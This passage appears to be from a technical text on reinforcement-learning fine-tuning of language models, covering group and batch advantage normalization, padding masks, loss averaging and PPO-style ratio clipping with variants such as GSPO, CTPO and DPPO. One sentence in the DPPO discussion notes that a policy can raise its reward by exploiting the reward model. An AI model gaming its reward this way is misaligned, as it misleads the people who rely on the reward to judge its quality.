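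Dividing by a group's standard deviation can greatly magnify tiny reward differences, but the resulting advantages stay bounded. In a group of $k$ responses, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{k-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight responses. The limit is higher in a large batch, at 32 for 1,024 responses. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0.

Hu and colleagues instead normalize over the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. One version of their method uses a single response per prompt. Another first subtracts the group's mean and then whitens over the batch. Their results mostly favor the change:

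| Test | Batch statistics | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General chat (Chat-Arena-Hard) | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Logic puzzles, average | 62.1 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2024, trained on other problems | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| MATH-500, same kind of problems as in training | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average | 24.1 | 22.6 |

In one test, they trained on only 30 problems from AIME 2024. GRPO reached 95% on those problems but 0% on AIME 2025, while the batch version reached 71% and 2.5%. The batch version fitted the training problems less closely, which may explain some of its advantage on AIME 2025.

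None of these comparisons isolates the standard deviation. In most of them the mean also comes from the batch instead of the group, and the version for tool use has a different KL term.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation separately from that of subtracting the mean. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard mathematical problems, using eight responses for each of 128 prompts. Subtracting the batch mean without dividing by the standard deviation made training more stable and more effective on easy problems, where nearly all rewards are the same. Their preferred recipe still divides by the batch's standard deviation, after subtracting the group's mean. Together with a loss averaged over tokens, this recipe beat GRPO on average across six mathematics benchmarks.

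Other results suggest that the choice often matters little. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning model, compared minibatch normalization, group normalization, and no normalization. Neither the evaluation results nor the growth in response length differed significantly, and the developers chose minibatch normalization. But removing the division by the standard deviation can do harm. In the GDPO tool-calling tests, GRPO without it never learned the correct format.

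### Graded rewards and several agents

The case against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when rewards have many possible values. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu et al., 2026) scores responses from 0 to 1 using rubrics, an overall rating and automatic checks. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 become the same three values, even though they describe a much smaller difference in quality. The paper instead subtracts the mean and multiplies by 6, which gives −3, 0 and 3 for the first group and −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the second.

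Small differences in rewards assigned by language models are often noise. Weng and colleagues scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 selected prompts ten times. The sign of a response's advantage flipped between scorings in 18.6% of cases when language models alone did the scoring, and in 11.8% when a program also checked explicit requirements such as length. In one diagnostic run with a 7-billion-parameter model, multiplying advantages by a fixed factor of 6 led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward than dividing them by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. A single run is limited evidence, and the fixed factor also changes the size of the updates, making them larger than GRPO's when a group's standard deviation is above 1/6 and smaller when it is below. Weng and colleagues accept that dividing by the standard deviation is often reasonable for rewards of 0 or 1.

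Systems of several cooperating models provide the best case for normalization, provided that the statistics come from the right data. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained three agents to answer questions: one decides whether more evidence is needed, one searches, and one writes the answer. All three receive the same final reward, and ordinary GRPO normalizes it with one mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for the whole group of attempts. But the agents don't act equally often in every attempt. If agent $k$'s own steps have mean reward $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, its average squared gradient grows by a factor of about

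$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, and the search agent acts once in one successful attempt, four times in the failed one, and not at all in the others. Its mean reward over those five actions is 0.2, compared with 0.875 for the group, and the factor is 5.6. Normalizing with the agent's own mean and standard deviation brings the factor back to 1.

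Feng and colleagues tested each part separately on search tasks, with a different 7-billion-parameter model for each agent. The figures are average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | Shared | 28.0% |
| Per agent | Shared | 39.1% |
| Shared | Per agent | 42.9% |
| Per agent | Per agent | 43.8% |

Correcting the standard deviation helped more than correcting the mean. These gains are unusually large because training with shared statistics had failed in this setup. The system had learned to stop calling the search agent. When all three agents used the same 7-billion-parameter model, separate statistics raised accuracy only from 41.5% to 42.5%.

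## Padding masks and the averages they control

Whitening and both losses depend on averages over tokens. Computing these averages requires identifying which positions in a batch hold text and choosing how much weight to give a token in a long response compared with one in a short response.

### Padding and token positions

A GPU processes a batch as a rectangular array with one row per text, so shorter texts need padding. A 35-token summary in a 53-token row needs 18 padding tokens, about a third of the row. If one answer to a math problem takes 1,000 tokens and another takes 20,000, padding fills 95% of the shorter answer's row.

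For generation, padding goes on the left. The model adds each new token at the right end of the row, so padding there would separate the prompt from the response. For training on finished texts, padding usually goes on the right. Each token in these models attends only to earlier tokens, so padding on the right cannot affect the text before it. The end of the text is also easy to find, because it comes just before the first padding token.

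Huang and colleagues used both layouts in their TL;DR replication, with a padding token distinct from the EOS token so that the mask would not hide the end of a response. They trained the reward model on rows of 638 tokens padded on the right. During PPO, it scored rows of 565 tokens, each made up of a prompt padded on the left to 512 tokens and 53 response positions. With left padding, the attention mask has to hide the padding before the prompt, and the search for the end of the text has to start after the prompt. With adjusted attention masks, the 6.9B reward model's average score differed by only 0.0005 between the layouts, negligible against a standard deviation of 1.9.

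Hiding the padding isn't enough for a model like GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position number. The program also has to number the real tokens as if the padding weren't there. If $M_j$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding, the number for position $t$ is the count of real tokens before it, $\sum_{j<t} M_j$. The 2023 post by Huang and colleagues shows this for a one-token prompt, two padding tokens and a three-token response:

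| Layout | Position numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt, padding, padding, response (OpenAI's 2019 code) | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Padding, padding, prompt, response (Hugging Face) | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| The second layout without adjustment | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

In the first two rows, the real tokens have position numbers 0 to 3, and GPT-2 produced the same outputs for them up to rounding. In the third row, the prompt starts at position 2, so the model's probabilities would depend on the amount of padding. Hugging Face's generation function already adjusts position numbers for padding, and generation collapsed when the post's code also supplied them. If the training pass omits this adjustment, PPO's probability ratio will differ from 1 before the policy has changed.

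Pythia and many newer models encode only the distance between tokens, so shifting every position by the same amount doesn't affect them. Padding between the prompt and the response does, because it changes the distance between their tokens.

### Masked mean and variance

The masked mean and variance of values $x_i$ are

$$m = \frac{\sum_i M_i x_i}{\sum_i M_i}, \qquad v = \frac{\sum_i M_i (x_i-m)^2}{\sum_i M_i}.$$

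Suppose a batch contains a 2-token response whose advantages are all 1 and a 6-token response whose advantages are all −0.5. If the batch is stored in rows of 6 tokens, the short response has four padding positions, which usually hold zeros. The masked mean over the 8 real tokens is −1/8 = −0.125, and the masked standard deviation is 0.650. If the program counts the padding too, it divides by 12 instead of 8, and the mean becomes −0.083 and the standard deviation 0.534.

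| Calculation | Short response, each token | Long response, each token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw advantage | 1 | −0.5 |
| Whitened with the mask | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Whitened with padding, rows of 6 | 2.03 | −0.78 |
| Whitened with padding, rows of 20 | 3.48 | −1.61 |

When whitening includes the padding zeros, they pull the mean toward 0 and shrink the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages. If the mean is already near 0 and a share $f$ of the positions holds real tokens rather than padding, the advantages grow by a factor of about $1/\sqrt f$. In a batch padded to the length of its longest response, one very long response can therefore enlarge the updates for all the others.

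The mask must be applied again after whitening, because subtracting the mean changes the padding's zeros to 0.19 in this example. The code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* computes the statistics from real tokens only, then multiplies the whitened values by the mask. OpenAI's 2019 whitening function has no mask. This was safe because its responses were all 24 tokens long, but it would not be safe for responses of varying length.

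### Where the mask has to act

| Quantity | Effect of leaving out the mask |
| --- | --- |
| KL penalty | Log-ratios at padding tokens count as drift from the SFT model and become rewards after the response has ended |
| Token rewards | The score can land on padding, and reward whitening can give padding a nonzero reward |
| Values | The critic's predictions for padding enter the advantages, although the value after the last token should be 0 |
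| Advantages | The mean and standard deviation depend on the amount of padding |
| Policy loss | The policy can learn to make padding tokens more or less likely, and the average divides by too many positions |
| Value loss | The critic spends part of its training on predicting the reward after padding |

Masking only the final losses doesn't fix the first three errors. GAE runs backward from the end of the row, so by then the errors have already changed the advantages of real tokens. In the worked example at the start, the last token of the four-token response had an advantage of 0.195. Adding 18 padding positions raises that advantage to 0.50 if the critic predicts 0.5 at each of them.

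*Lecture 4* lists a related bug, where the code puts the score in the last column of the row instead of on the last generated token. With 18 padding positions, value estimates of zero at those positions and $\lambda = 0.95$, only $0.95^{18}$, or about 40%, of the score reaches the last real token's advantage. If the code then zeroes the rewards on padding, the score disappears.

Errors in the KL penalty also affect the measured drift. A log-ratio of 0.1 at each of the 18 positions would add 1.8 to the response's KL estimate, and a program that adjusts $\beta$ to hit a KL target would then raise $\beta$.

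The loss mask must also exclude the prompt. RLHF Book warns that including prompt tokens inflates the policy loss and wastes gradient on text that the policy didn't generate. A quick test for padding errors is to process the same batch twice, adding ten padding positions to each row the second time. The advantages and losses should stay the same up to rounding, unless the loss is meant to be divided by the padded row length.

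### Padding inside a group's statistics

Averaging before masking is sometimes right. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO's clipped loss, sampling four responses per prompt. Their program gives each token its own reward and normalizes it against the rewards at the same position in the other three responses. It computes the mean and standard deviation over the full padded arrays, then applies the mask.

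Each padded position in these arrays holds the response's correctness score times 1.1, the reward of a token without a length penalty, rather than zero. Suppose wrong answers score 0. At some late position, two correct responses and a wrong one have ended, and a fourth, correct response is still running with a token reward of 1.05. The four values are 1.1, 1.1, 0 and 1.05, and the running response gets an advantage of 0.44.

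A program that masked first would have only one reward at that position and nothing to compare it with. Filling the padding with zeros would be worse, because the running response would then get an advantage of 1.5 for any positive reward and so benefit merely from outlasting the others. The padded values in this program keep finished responses in the comparison, which seems reasonable for statistics taken position by position, but the statistics then mix penalized and unpenalized rewards. Chen and colleagues point out that changing a reward at one position can also change the advantages of other responses.

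### Three ways to average the loss

Once the mask has removed the padding, the program still has to combine the token losses $\ell_{i,t}$ into one number. For $B$ responses with lengths $L_i$, the common choices are

$$\frac1B\sum_i\frac1{L_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}, \qquad \frac{\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i L_i}, \qquad \frac1B\sum_i\frac1{L_{\max}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}.$$

The first averages within each response and then across responses, as the original GRPO does. The second averages over all tokens in the batch, as DAPO does. The third, from Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant such as the maximum response length. In code, the first two often go by the names that *ARLArena* (2026) uses, "seq-mean-token-mean" and "token-mean". The responses of 2 and 6 tokens show how the weights differ:

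| Averaging | Each token, short response | Each token, long response | Whole short response | Whole long response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per response | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Per token | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fixed length of 6 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

Within one batch, the second and third methods differ only by a scale factor. Across batches, per-token averaging gives each token less weight when responses are long, while a fixed divisor keeps the weight the same.

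Distributed training can easily break per-token averaging. If one GPU holds the short response and another the long one, and each divides by its own token count before the gradients are averaged, tokens in the short response again get a weight of 0.25 and those in the long one 0.083. To prevent this, the devices have to share the total token count before dividing.

#### How dividing by length changes the goal

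If a response $y$ of length $L$ has the same advantage $A$ at every token, summing over its tokens makes it contribute $A\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$ to the first gradient step, when every ratio is 1. Averaged over samples, this is the gradient of the expected reward. Dividing the sum by $L$ makes the contribution $(A/L)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, so the policy trains as if the reward were $A/L$.

For a correct answer with an advantage of 1, this quantity is 0.01 at 100 tokens and 0.001 at 1,000, which favors short correct answers. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, it is −0.01 and −0.001, so a longer wrong answer is penalized less. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, identified this bias and found the same division by response length in five open-source PPO programs, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, although PPO's objective doesn't include it. The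 paper suggests that the division may be a habit carried over from pretraining, where every row has the same length and the division is harmless.

Per-response averaging can bias a model against long answers, as *Lecture 4* warns, but only when the responses have positive advantages. Under per-token averaging, long responses supply more of the gradient. This mainly adds noise, rather than encouraging long answers as the lecture warns it may, because the gradient of the expected reward requires a sum over tokens and the total token count is nearly constant in a large batch.

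That noise can be considerable. *EviRover* (2026) notes that per-token averaging reduces the effective number of responses behind an update. By the usual formula (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares), seven answers of 1,000 tokens and one of 20,000 count as 1.8 responses instead of 8. The paper also objects that group-based advantages sum to zero across responses but not across tokens. If wrong answers are three times as long as correct ones, the negative advantages summed over tokens are three times as large as the positive ones. This doesn't bias the expected gradient, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't, but it could make training less stable.

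### What changed in experiments

*DAPO* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematical problems with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With per-response averaging, very long answers full of gibberish and repetition received too little penalty per token, and responses grew too long and the policy's choices too random. Switching to per-token averaging raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, as one of a series of changes that together raised it from 30% to 50%. The developers added these changes one after another, so the gain from each might have been different in another order. They kept per-token averaging mainly because it made training steadier and length grow more gradually.

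The Dr. GRPO experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from the MATH dataset. Responses grew longer with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO stopped this continued growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter, without hurting accuracy. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives separate evidence that wrong answers drive the lengthening. Its simpler alternative to GRPO produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained on correct ones alone.

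Later results depend on the model and the task. Liu and colleagues found in *Tricks or Traps?* that per-token averaging improved learning speed and peak accuracy for the base version of Qwen3-8B, especially on hard problems. For the instruction-tuned version, per-response averaging was better on most datasets. They suggest that this model already reasons stably and gains nothing from equal token weights. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reported no clear gain from Dr. GRPO over GRPO.

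Designers in 2026 often choose an averaging method based on what length means in their task. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning. It uses per-token averaging because per-response averaging would weaken learning in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) trains agents whose single attempt at a task may be split into several training samples. Per-response averaging would give more weight to attempts that produce more samples. Per-token averaging avoids this, but it became unstable late in training when a batch contained many long failures. *Agent Lightning v1.0* therefore averages over all the tokens in each attempt, then weights attempts equally. This is more stable, but it brings back the division by length, now applied to whole attempts.

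The largest study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It found that loss averaging and normalization mostly affected how efficiently a model improved with more computation, and had little effect on the performance it eventually approached.

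## Clipping the probability ratio

Averaging sets each token's weight in an update, while ratio clipping can remove a token from the update altogether. Whether clipping removes a token depends on how far the token's probability has moved since the policy sampled it and on the sign of its advantage.

### Which tokens lose their gradient

Without clipping, a token contributes $\rho_t \hat A_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ to the gradient. Clipping multiplies this by

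$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat A_t > 0 \text{ and } \rho_t > 1+\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat A_t < 0 \text{ and } \rho_t < 1-\varepsilon,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table shows the resulting push on a token's probability for a clip range of 0.2, as a multiple of the size of the token's advantage.

| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
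| 0.7 | 0.7, upward | 0 |
| 1 | 1, upward | 1, downward |
| 1.3 | 0 | 1.3, downward |
| 3 | 0 | 3, downward |

The zeros are the cases in which the token has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favors.

Clipping sets no upper limit on the downward push on a token's probability when the advantage is negative. If a token in a bad response has risen from a probability of 0.001 to 0.003, perhaps because it also appears in good responses, it gets three times the usual downward push. The push is in the right direction, but a few such tokens can make up a large part of a small minibatch's gradient.

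### How far the policy can still move

Clipping takes effect only after a ratio has left the range. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing and the learning rate determines how far the policy moves. The TL;DR replication takes four steps per batch, so clipping can affect only the last three. Tülu 3's largest run takes one step per batch, so clipping never takes effect if the ratios start at 1. A single step can carry a ratio from 1.1 to 1.5. Clipping then stops that token's own loss term from raising the ratio further, but it doesn't bring the ratio back to the limit of 1.2.

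The clipping range also resets with every batch. A token whose probability rose by the full 20% in each batch would go from 0.01 to above 0.9 in 25 batches, and the TL;DR replication trained on about 1,950 batches. Only the KL penalty penalizes this accumulated drift, because it always compares the policy with the same SFT model.

Zheng and colleagues varied the clip range on their 7-billion-parameter chat models and found that it had little effect on the results. Clipping also didn't steady training as well as a KL penalty did. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and contrast this with earlier work at Anthropic, which used 0.001 and saw no significant effect from the penalty.

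Their other settings may explain part of the result. They sampled 128 responses at a time, trained on minibatches of 32 and used a policy learning rate of only $5\times10^{-7}$. If most ratios stayed close to 1, a clip range of 0.1 would have nearly the same effect as one of 0.3. The finding supports keeping the default range in a similar setup, but it doesn't show that PPO would work without clipping when it reuses data more heavily.

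Zheng and colleagues also tried fixing the old policy at the reference model instead of updating it with each batch. This caused only fluctuations late in the run, although they had expected it to damage training. Combined with a KL penalty, fixing the old policy made training steadier but the final policy worse.

### Why the ratio has to start at 1

When every ratio is 1, the first gradient step on a batch is an ordinary policy-gradient step. If each epoch has several minibatches, this is true only of the first one, because the weights change after it. If the ratios differ from 1 before any update, the program gives some tokens the wrong weight and may clip others before they have contributed to an update. Small errors can cause this. A current log-probability that is 0.18 too high puts the ratio at the upper limit of 1.2, and one that is 0.22 too low puts it at the lower limit of 0.8.

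Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, causes such errors. Huang and colleagues warn that it also makes the KL penalty unreliable. They turn it off during PPO and, for consistency, during supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training.

The sampling temperature can cause a larger error. A language model produces a number called a logit for each possible token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the value Huang and colleagues use, first divides the logits by 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The training pass has to divide its logits by 0.7 too.

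Suppose the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.7, these become 0.958 and 0.042. If the program stores the second pair but leaves out the temperature when it recomputes the probabilities during training, the ratios start at 0.9/0.958 = 0.94 and 0.1/0.042 = 2.4. The rarer token's ratio starts far above the clip range, so the token gets no gradient when its advantage is positive.

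Leaving out the temperature in both places is harder to notice. The ratios start at 1 again, but the program computes the gradient for a distribution it didn't sample from, so the proof that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient no longer holds. If every advantage were 1, the average gradient on the likelier token's logit should be zero, but here it is 0.958 − 0.9 = 0.058. A value function that slightly underestimates returns would therefore make the policy favor likely tokens more and more.

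Logging the largest and smallest ratio at the first gradient step is an easy way to test for the dropout error and the one-sided temperature error. The clip fraction at later steps is less useful for this because it also depends on the learning rate and on details such as the version of the Adam optimizer.

### What a range of 0.2 means over a vocabulary

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, most with tiny probabilities. With a clip range of 0.2, each token's probability can change by 20% of its old value before clipping stops its gradient. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, a change of 0.002, while a token at 0.9 can fall to 0.72, a change 90 times as large. Clipping never stops the upward gradient of the token at 0.9, because its probability would have to reach 1.08. The same is true of every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.833.

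Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this matters by comparing the ratio with the total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the changes in all the tokens' probabilities, and it equals

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho(a)-1|\,\big].$$

The theory behind PPO is based on limiting how far the whole token distribution moves. PPO clipping uses only the probability ratio of the sampled token, so it estimates an average over all possible tokens from a single sample.

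In one example, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, which is inside the clipping range, although the total variation distance is 0.19. Suppose the other tokens' probabilities each rise by a factor of 20, from a total of 0.01 to 0.20. Half of $|\rho-1|$ then gives the right distance on average, but no single estimate is close. When the old policy samples the common token, which happens 99% of the time, the estimate is 0.096, about half the true distance. In the remaining 1% of cases it is 9.5, or 50 times the true distance.

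Rare tokens also leave the range more easily. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives an approximate standard deviation for the ratio after a small change in the logits:

$$\sigma_\rho \approx \kappa\,(1-\pi_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\kappa$ grows with the size of the update. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.099 for a token at 0.01 and 0.01 for a token at 0.9. The limit of 0.2 is then about two standard deviations away for the rare token and 20 for the common one. Measured variances came close to this formula. They grew with $1-\pi_{\text{old}}$ raised to the power 1.90, compared with the predicted 2.

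Clipping can thus change which tokens the policy learns from. With few gradient steps per batch, improbable tokens produce the largest gradients. With many steps, their ratios spread out, clipping removes more of them, and probable tokens dominate. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* uses this to reconcile two findings that seemed to conflict. One team, taking 16 steps per batch, had improved results by training only on tokens where the model was uncertain, which tend to be improbable. Another, taking two steps per batch, had improved results by keeping improbable tokens from dominating the update.

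Qi and colleagues tested whether clipping low-probability tokens slows learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math problems with GRPO and did not clip tokens whose probability was below 0.1 when sampled. The reward rose considerably faster than in the unmodified run, where most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15 and many came from positions where the next-token distribution had high entropy.

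### Unequal bounds

DAPO, whose loss averaging the previous section described, separates the two limits:

$$\text{clip}(\rho_t,\;1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\;1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2,\quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28.$$

The higher upper limit, called Clip-Higher, lets rare tokens gain more probability. It is meant to prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step and stops sampling alternatives. The extra room is small in absolute terms, since a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012.

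Raising the upper limit to 1.28 also corrects an imbalance in the original range. A token whose probability falls by the full 20% in one batch and rises by the full 20% in the next ends at 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of its original probability. With the higher limit, it can end at 0.8 × 1.28 ≈ 1.02.

Clip-Higher was only one of DAPO's changes, so DAPO's overall gain says little about the bounds themselves. Qi and colleagues provide a closer test. Starting from limits of 0.2 and 0.28, they removed the upper limit, the lower limit or both, but only for tokens with probabilities below 0.1:

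| Limit removed for rare tokens | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Upper | Entropy stayed high, but learning was hardly faster |
| Lower | Much faster learning at first, then entropy collapse and a falling reward |
| Both | Fast and stable learning |

The first row supports DAPO's claim about entropy. But the gain in speed came from loosening the lower limit, which DAPO left at 0.2. Speed seems to depend more on how quickly the policy can discard bad rare tokens than on how quickly it can adopt good ones, though loosening only the lower limit eventually leaves too little variety.

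### Ratios for whole responses

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for a response of length $L$:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/L} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{L}\rho_t\Big)^{1/L}.$$

It then maximizes $\min\big(sA,\,\text{clip}(s,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big)$, averaged over responses, where $A$ is the response's group-based advantage. Clipping therefore removes the gradient for all tokens in a response or for none of them.

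Suppose a four-token response has ratios of 1.3, 0.9, 1 and 1. Their product is 1.17 and $s$, its fourth root, is 1.04, so GSPO keeps the whole response. With a positive advantage, PPO would have removed the first token's gradient. In a long response, a single token has little effect on $s$. If one token out of 1,000 becomes 100 times as probable and the others don't change, $s$ is only 1.005. For $s$ to reach 1.2, the probability of a 1,000-token response has to grow by a factor of about $10^{79}$, so a range of 0.2 would be very loose for GSPO.

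Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, point out that PPO's and GSPO's ratios both correct inexactly for the difference between the old and new policies. PPO's ratio accounts for the change in the current token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. The product of all the token ratios in a response would be exact, but it has very high variance. GSPO takes a root of this product, which reduces the variance but makes the correction inexact.

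CTPO multiplies the ratios only up to the current token. It leaves out the later ratios because they average 1 and would add noise without correcting anything at that position. The product still varies more as the text gets longer. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.02 at the first token and 0.2 at the hundredth. CTPO therefore widens the clipping range with the token's position $t$, using a lower limit of $e^{-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\sqrt t}$ and an upper limit of $e^{\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\sqrt t}$.

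Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters to solve math problems with Python. At both sizes, CTPO had a higher average score on four competition benchmarks than GRPO and GSPO. The widening range contributed to this gain, as tests without it showed. However, the proof that CTPO's correction is unbiased does not cover the method as used, because it requires an advantage that depends only on the text up to the current token. CTPO gives every token the group-based advantage of the finished response, which also depends on how the old policy continued the text.

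### Limits on the change in probability

Qi and colleagues keep a separate decision for each token but base it on how much probability has moved. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), removes a token's gradient if

$$D_t > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \big(\hat A_t>0,\ \rho_t>1 \quad\text{or}\quad \hat A_t<0,\ \rho_t<1\big).$$

As in PPO, the method always keeps gradients that push the ratio back toward 1. Ideally, $D_t$ would measure the change in the whole distribution, but storing the probability of every token in the vocabulary takes too much memory. The simplest substitute is the change in the sampled token's probability, $D_t = |\pi_{\text{now}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)|$. This can't exceed the total variation distance, but it can miss probability moving between other tokens. A more detailed version that also tracks the 20 most probable tokens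 performed about the same.

In their later work on critics, Qi and colleagues write the same limit as a clip range that depends on the token's old probability:

$$\text{clip}\!\left(\rho_t,\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\;1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right).$$

The table shows how far a token's probability can move before its gradient becomes zero. The limit of 0.05 in the last row is only an example.

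| Limit | Token at 0.01 | Token at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio, 0.2 in both directions | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.72 to 1 |
| Ratio, 0.2 down and 0.28 up | 0.008 to 0.0128 | 0.72 to 1 |
| Change in probability, 0.05 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The rare token can now become six times as probable or disappear entirely, while the common token has less room than before.

Qi and colleagues first tested stability on the 1,460 solvable problems from the critic experiments. Methods with no limit collapsed, even at a very low learning rate, while DPPO reached a nearly perfect reward. The methods that collapsed included CISPO, which caps the weight a ratio can give a token but never removes the token's gradient.

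They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates that lowered a token's probability when that probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. With the 0.5 threshold, the blocked updates made up at most 0.5% of all updates.

This experiment shows why some limit is necessary, but it is weaker evidence against PPO's particular limit. If a token's probability has fallen by 0.5, its ratio is at most 0.5, so a clip range of 0.2 would have blocked the same updates. The restriction that kept training stable would also have allowed a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, the example of a dangerous change that PPO permits. The evidence that PPO restrains rare tokens too much is stronger than the evidence that it restrains common tokens too little.

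The larger comparisons favor DPPO as a whole. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 math problems, in five setups. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and finished with higher scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. GRPO and CISPO often became unstable or collapsed, while DPPO stayed stable.

DPPO also raised a learned reward faster and further than GRPO on two chat datasets, with Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The Qwen model also reached a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so its answers had not degenerated like those of the collapsed policies in the reward-shaping experiments. The higher reward alone could not establish this, because a policy can also raise its reward by exploiting the reward model.

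Adaptive Clip Policy Optimization (ACPO), from *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, keeps limits on the ratio but sets them separately for different groups of tokens. It adjusts each group's limits according to how much the ratios in that group vary, so that clipping affects improbable tokens less disproportionately. With models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, ACPO outperformed DAPO and CISPO on mathematics, questions about tables and logic puzzles, with both few and many gradient steps per batch.

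### When sampling and training use different programs

Large training runs usually sample responses with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with a separate training engine. The two engines can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. If the program takes the old probabilities from the inference engine, the ratios differ from 1 before the first update, as they do with dropout.

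Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 500 questions. They sampled in several number formats that differ in precision, then recomputed the probabilities in 32-bit precision. FP16 stores ten bits for a number's digits, BF16 stores seven, and the 8-bit format FP8 stores three.

| Sampling format | Ratio off by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.10 | By more than 0.20 | Error in the gradient |
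| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| BF16 | 11.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| BF16 with 8-bit weights | 34.7% | 22.4% | 10.7% | 11.4% |

The last column gives the size of the bias, relative to the gradient, that results from ignoring the mismatch. The first two rows used vLLM, and the last row used Hugging Face's software with simulated 8-bit weights. In vLLM with BF16, moving from one prompt at a time to batches of 50 changed the probabilities about as much as switching from 32-bit precision to BF16 did.

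With 8-bit weights, about one token in ten starts with a probability ratio outside a clip range of 0.2. Such a token loses its gradient at PPO's first step only if its ratio is above the range and its advantage is positive, or its ratio is below the range and its advantage is negative. If positive and negative advantages are equally common and unrelated to the mismatch, this happens to about one token in twenty, not to every token outside the range as Wu and Xu conclude. The mismatch also affects tokens that start inside the range, since a ratio that starts at 1.15 can rise by only 0.05 before the token's gradient stops, but can fall by 0.35.

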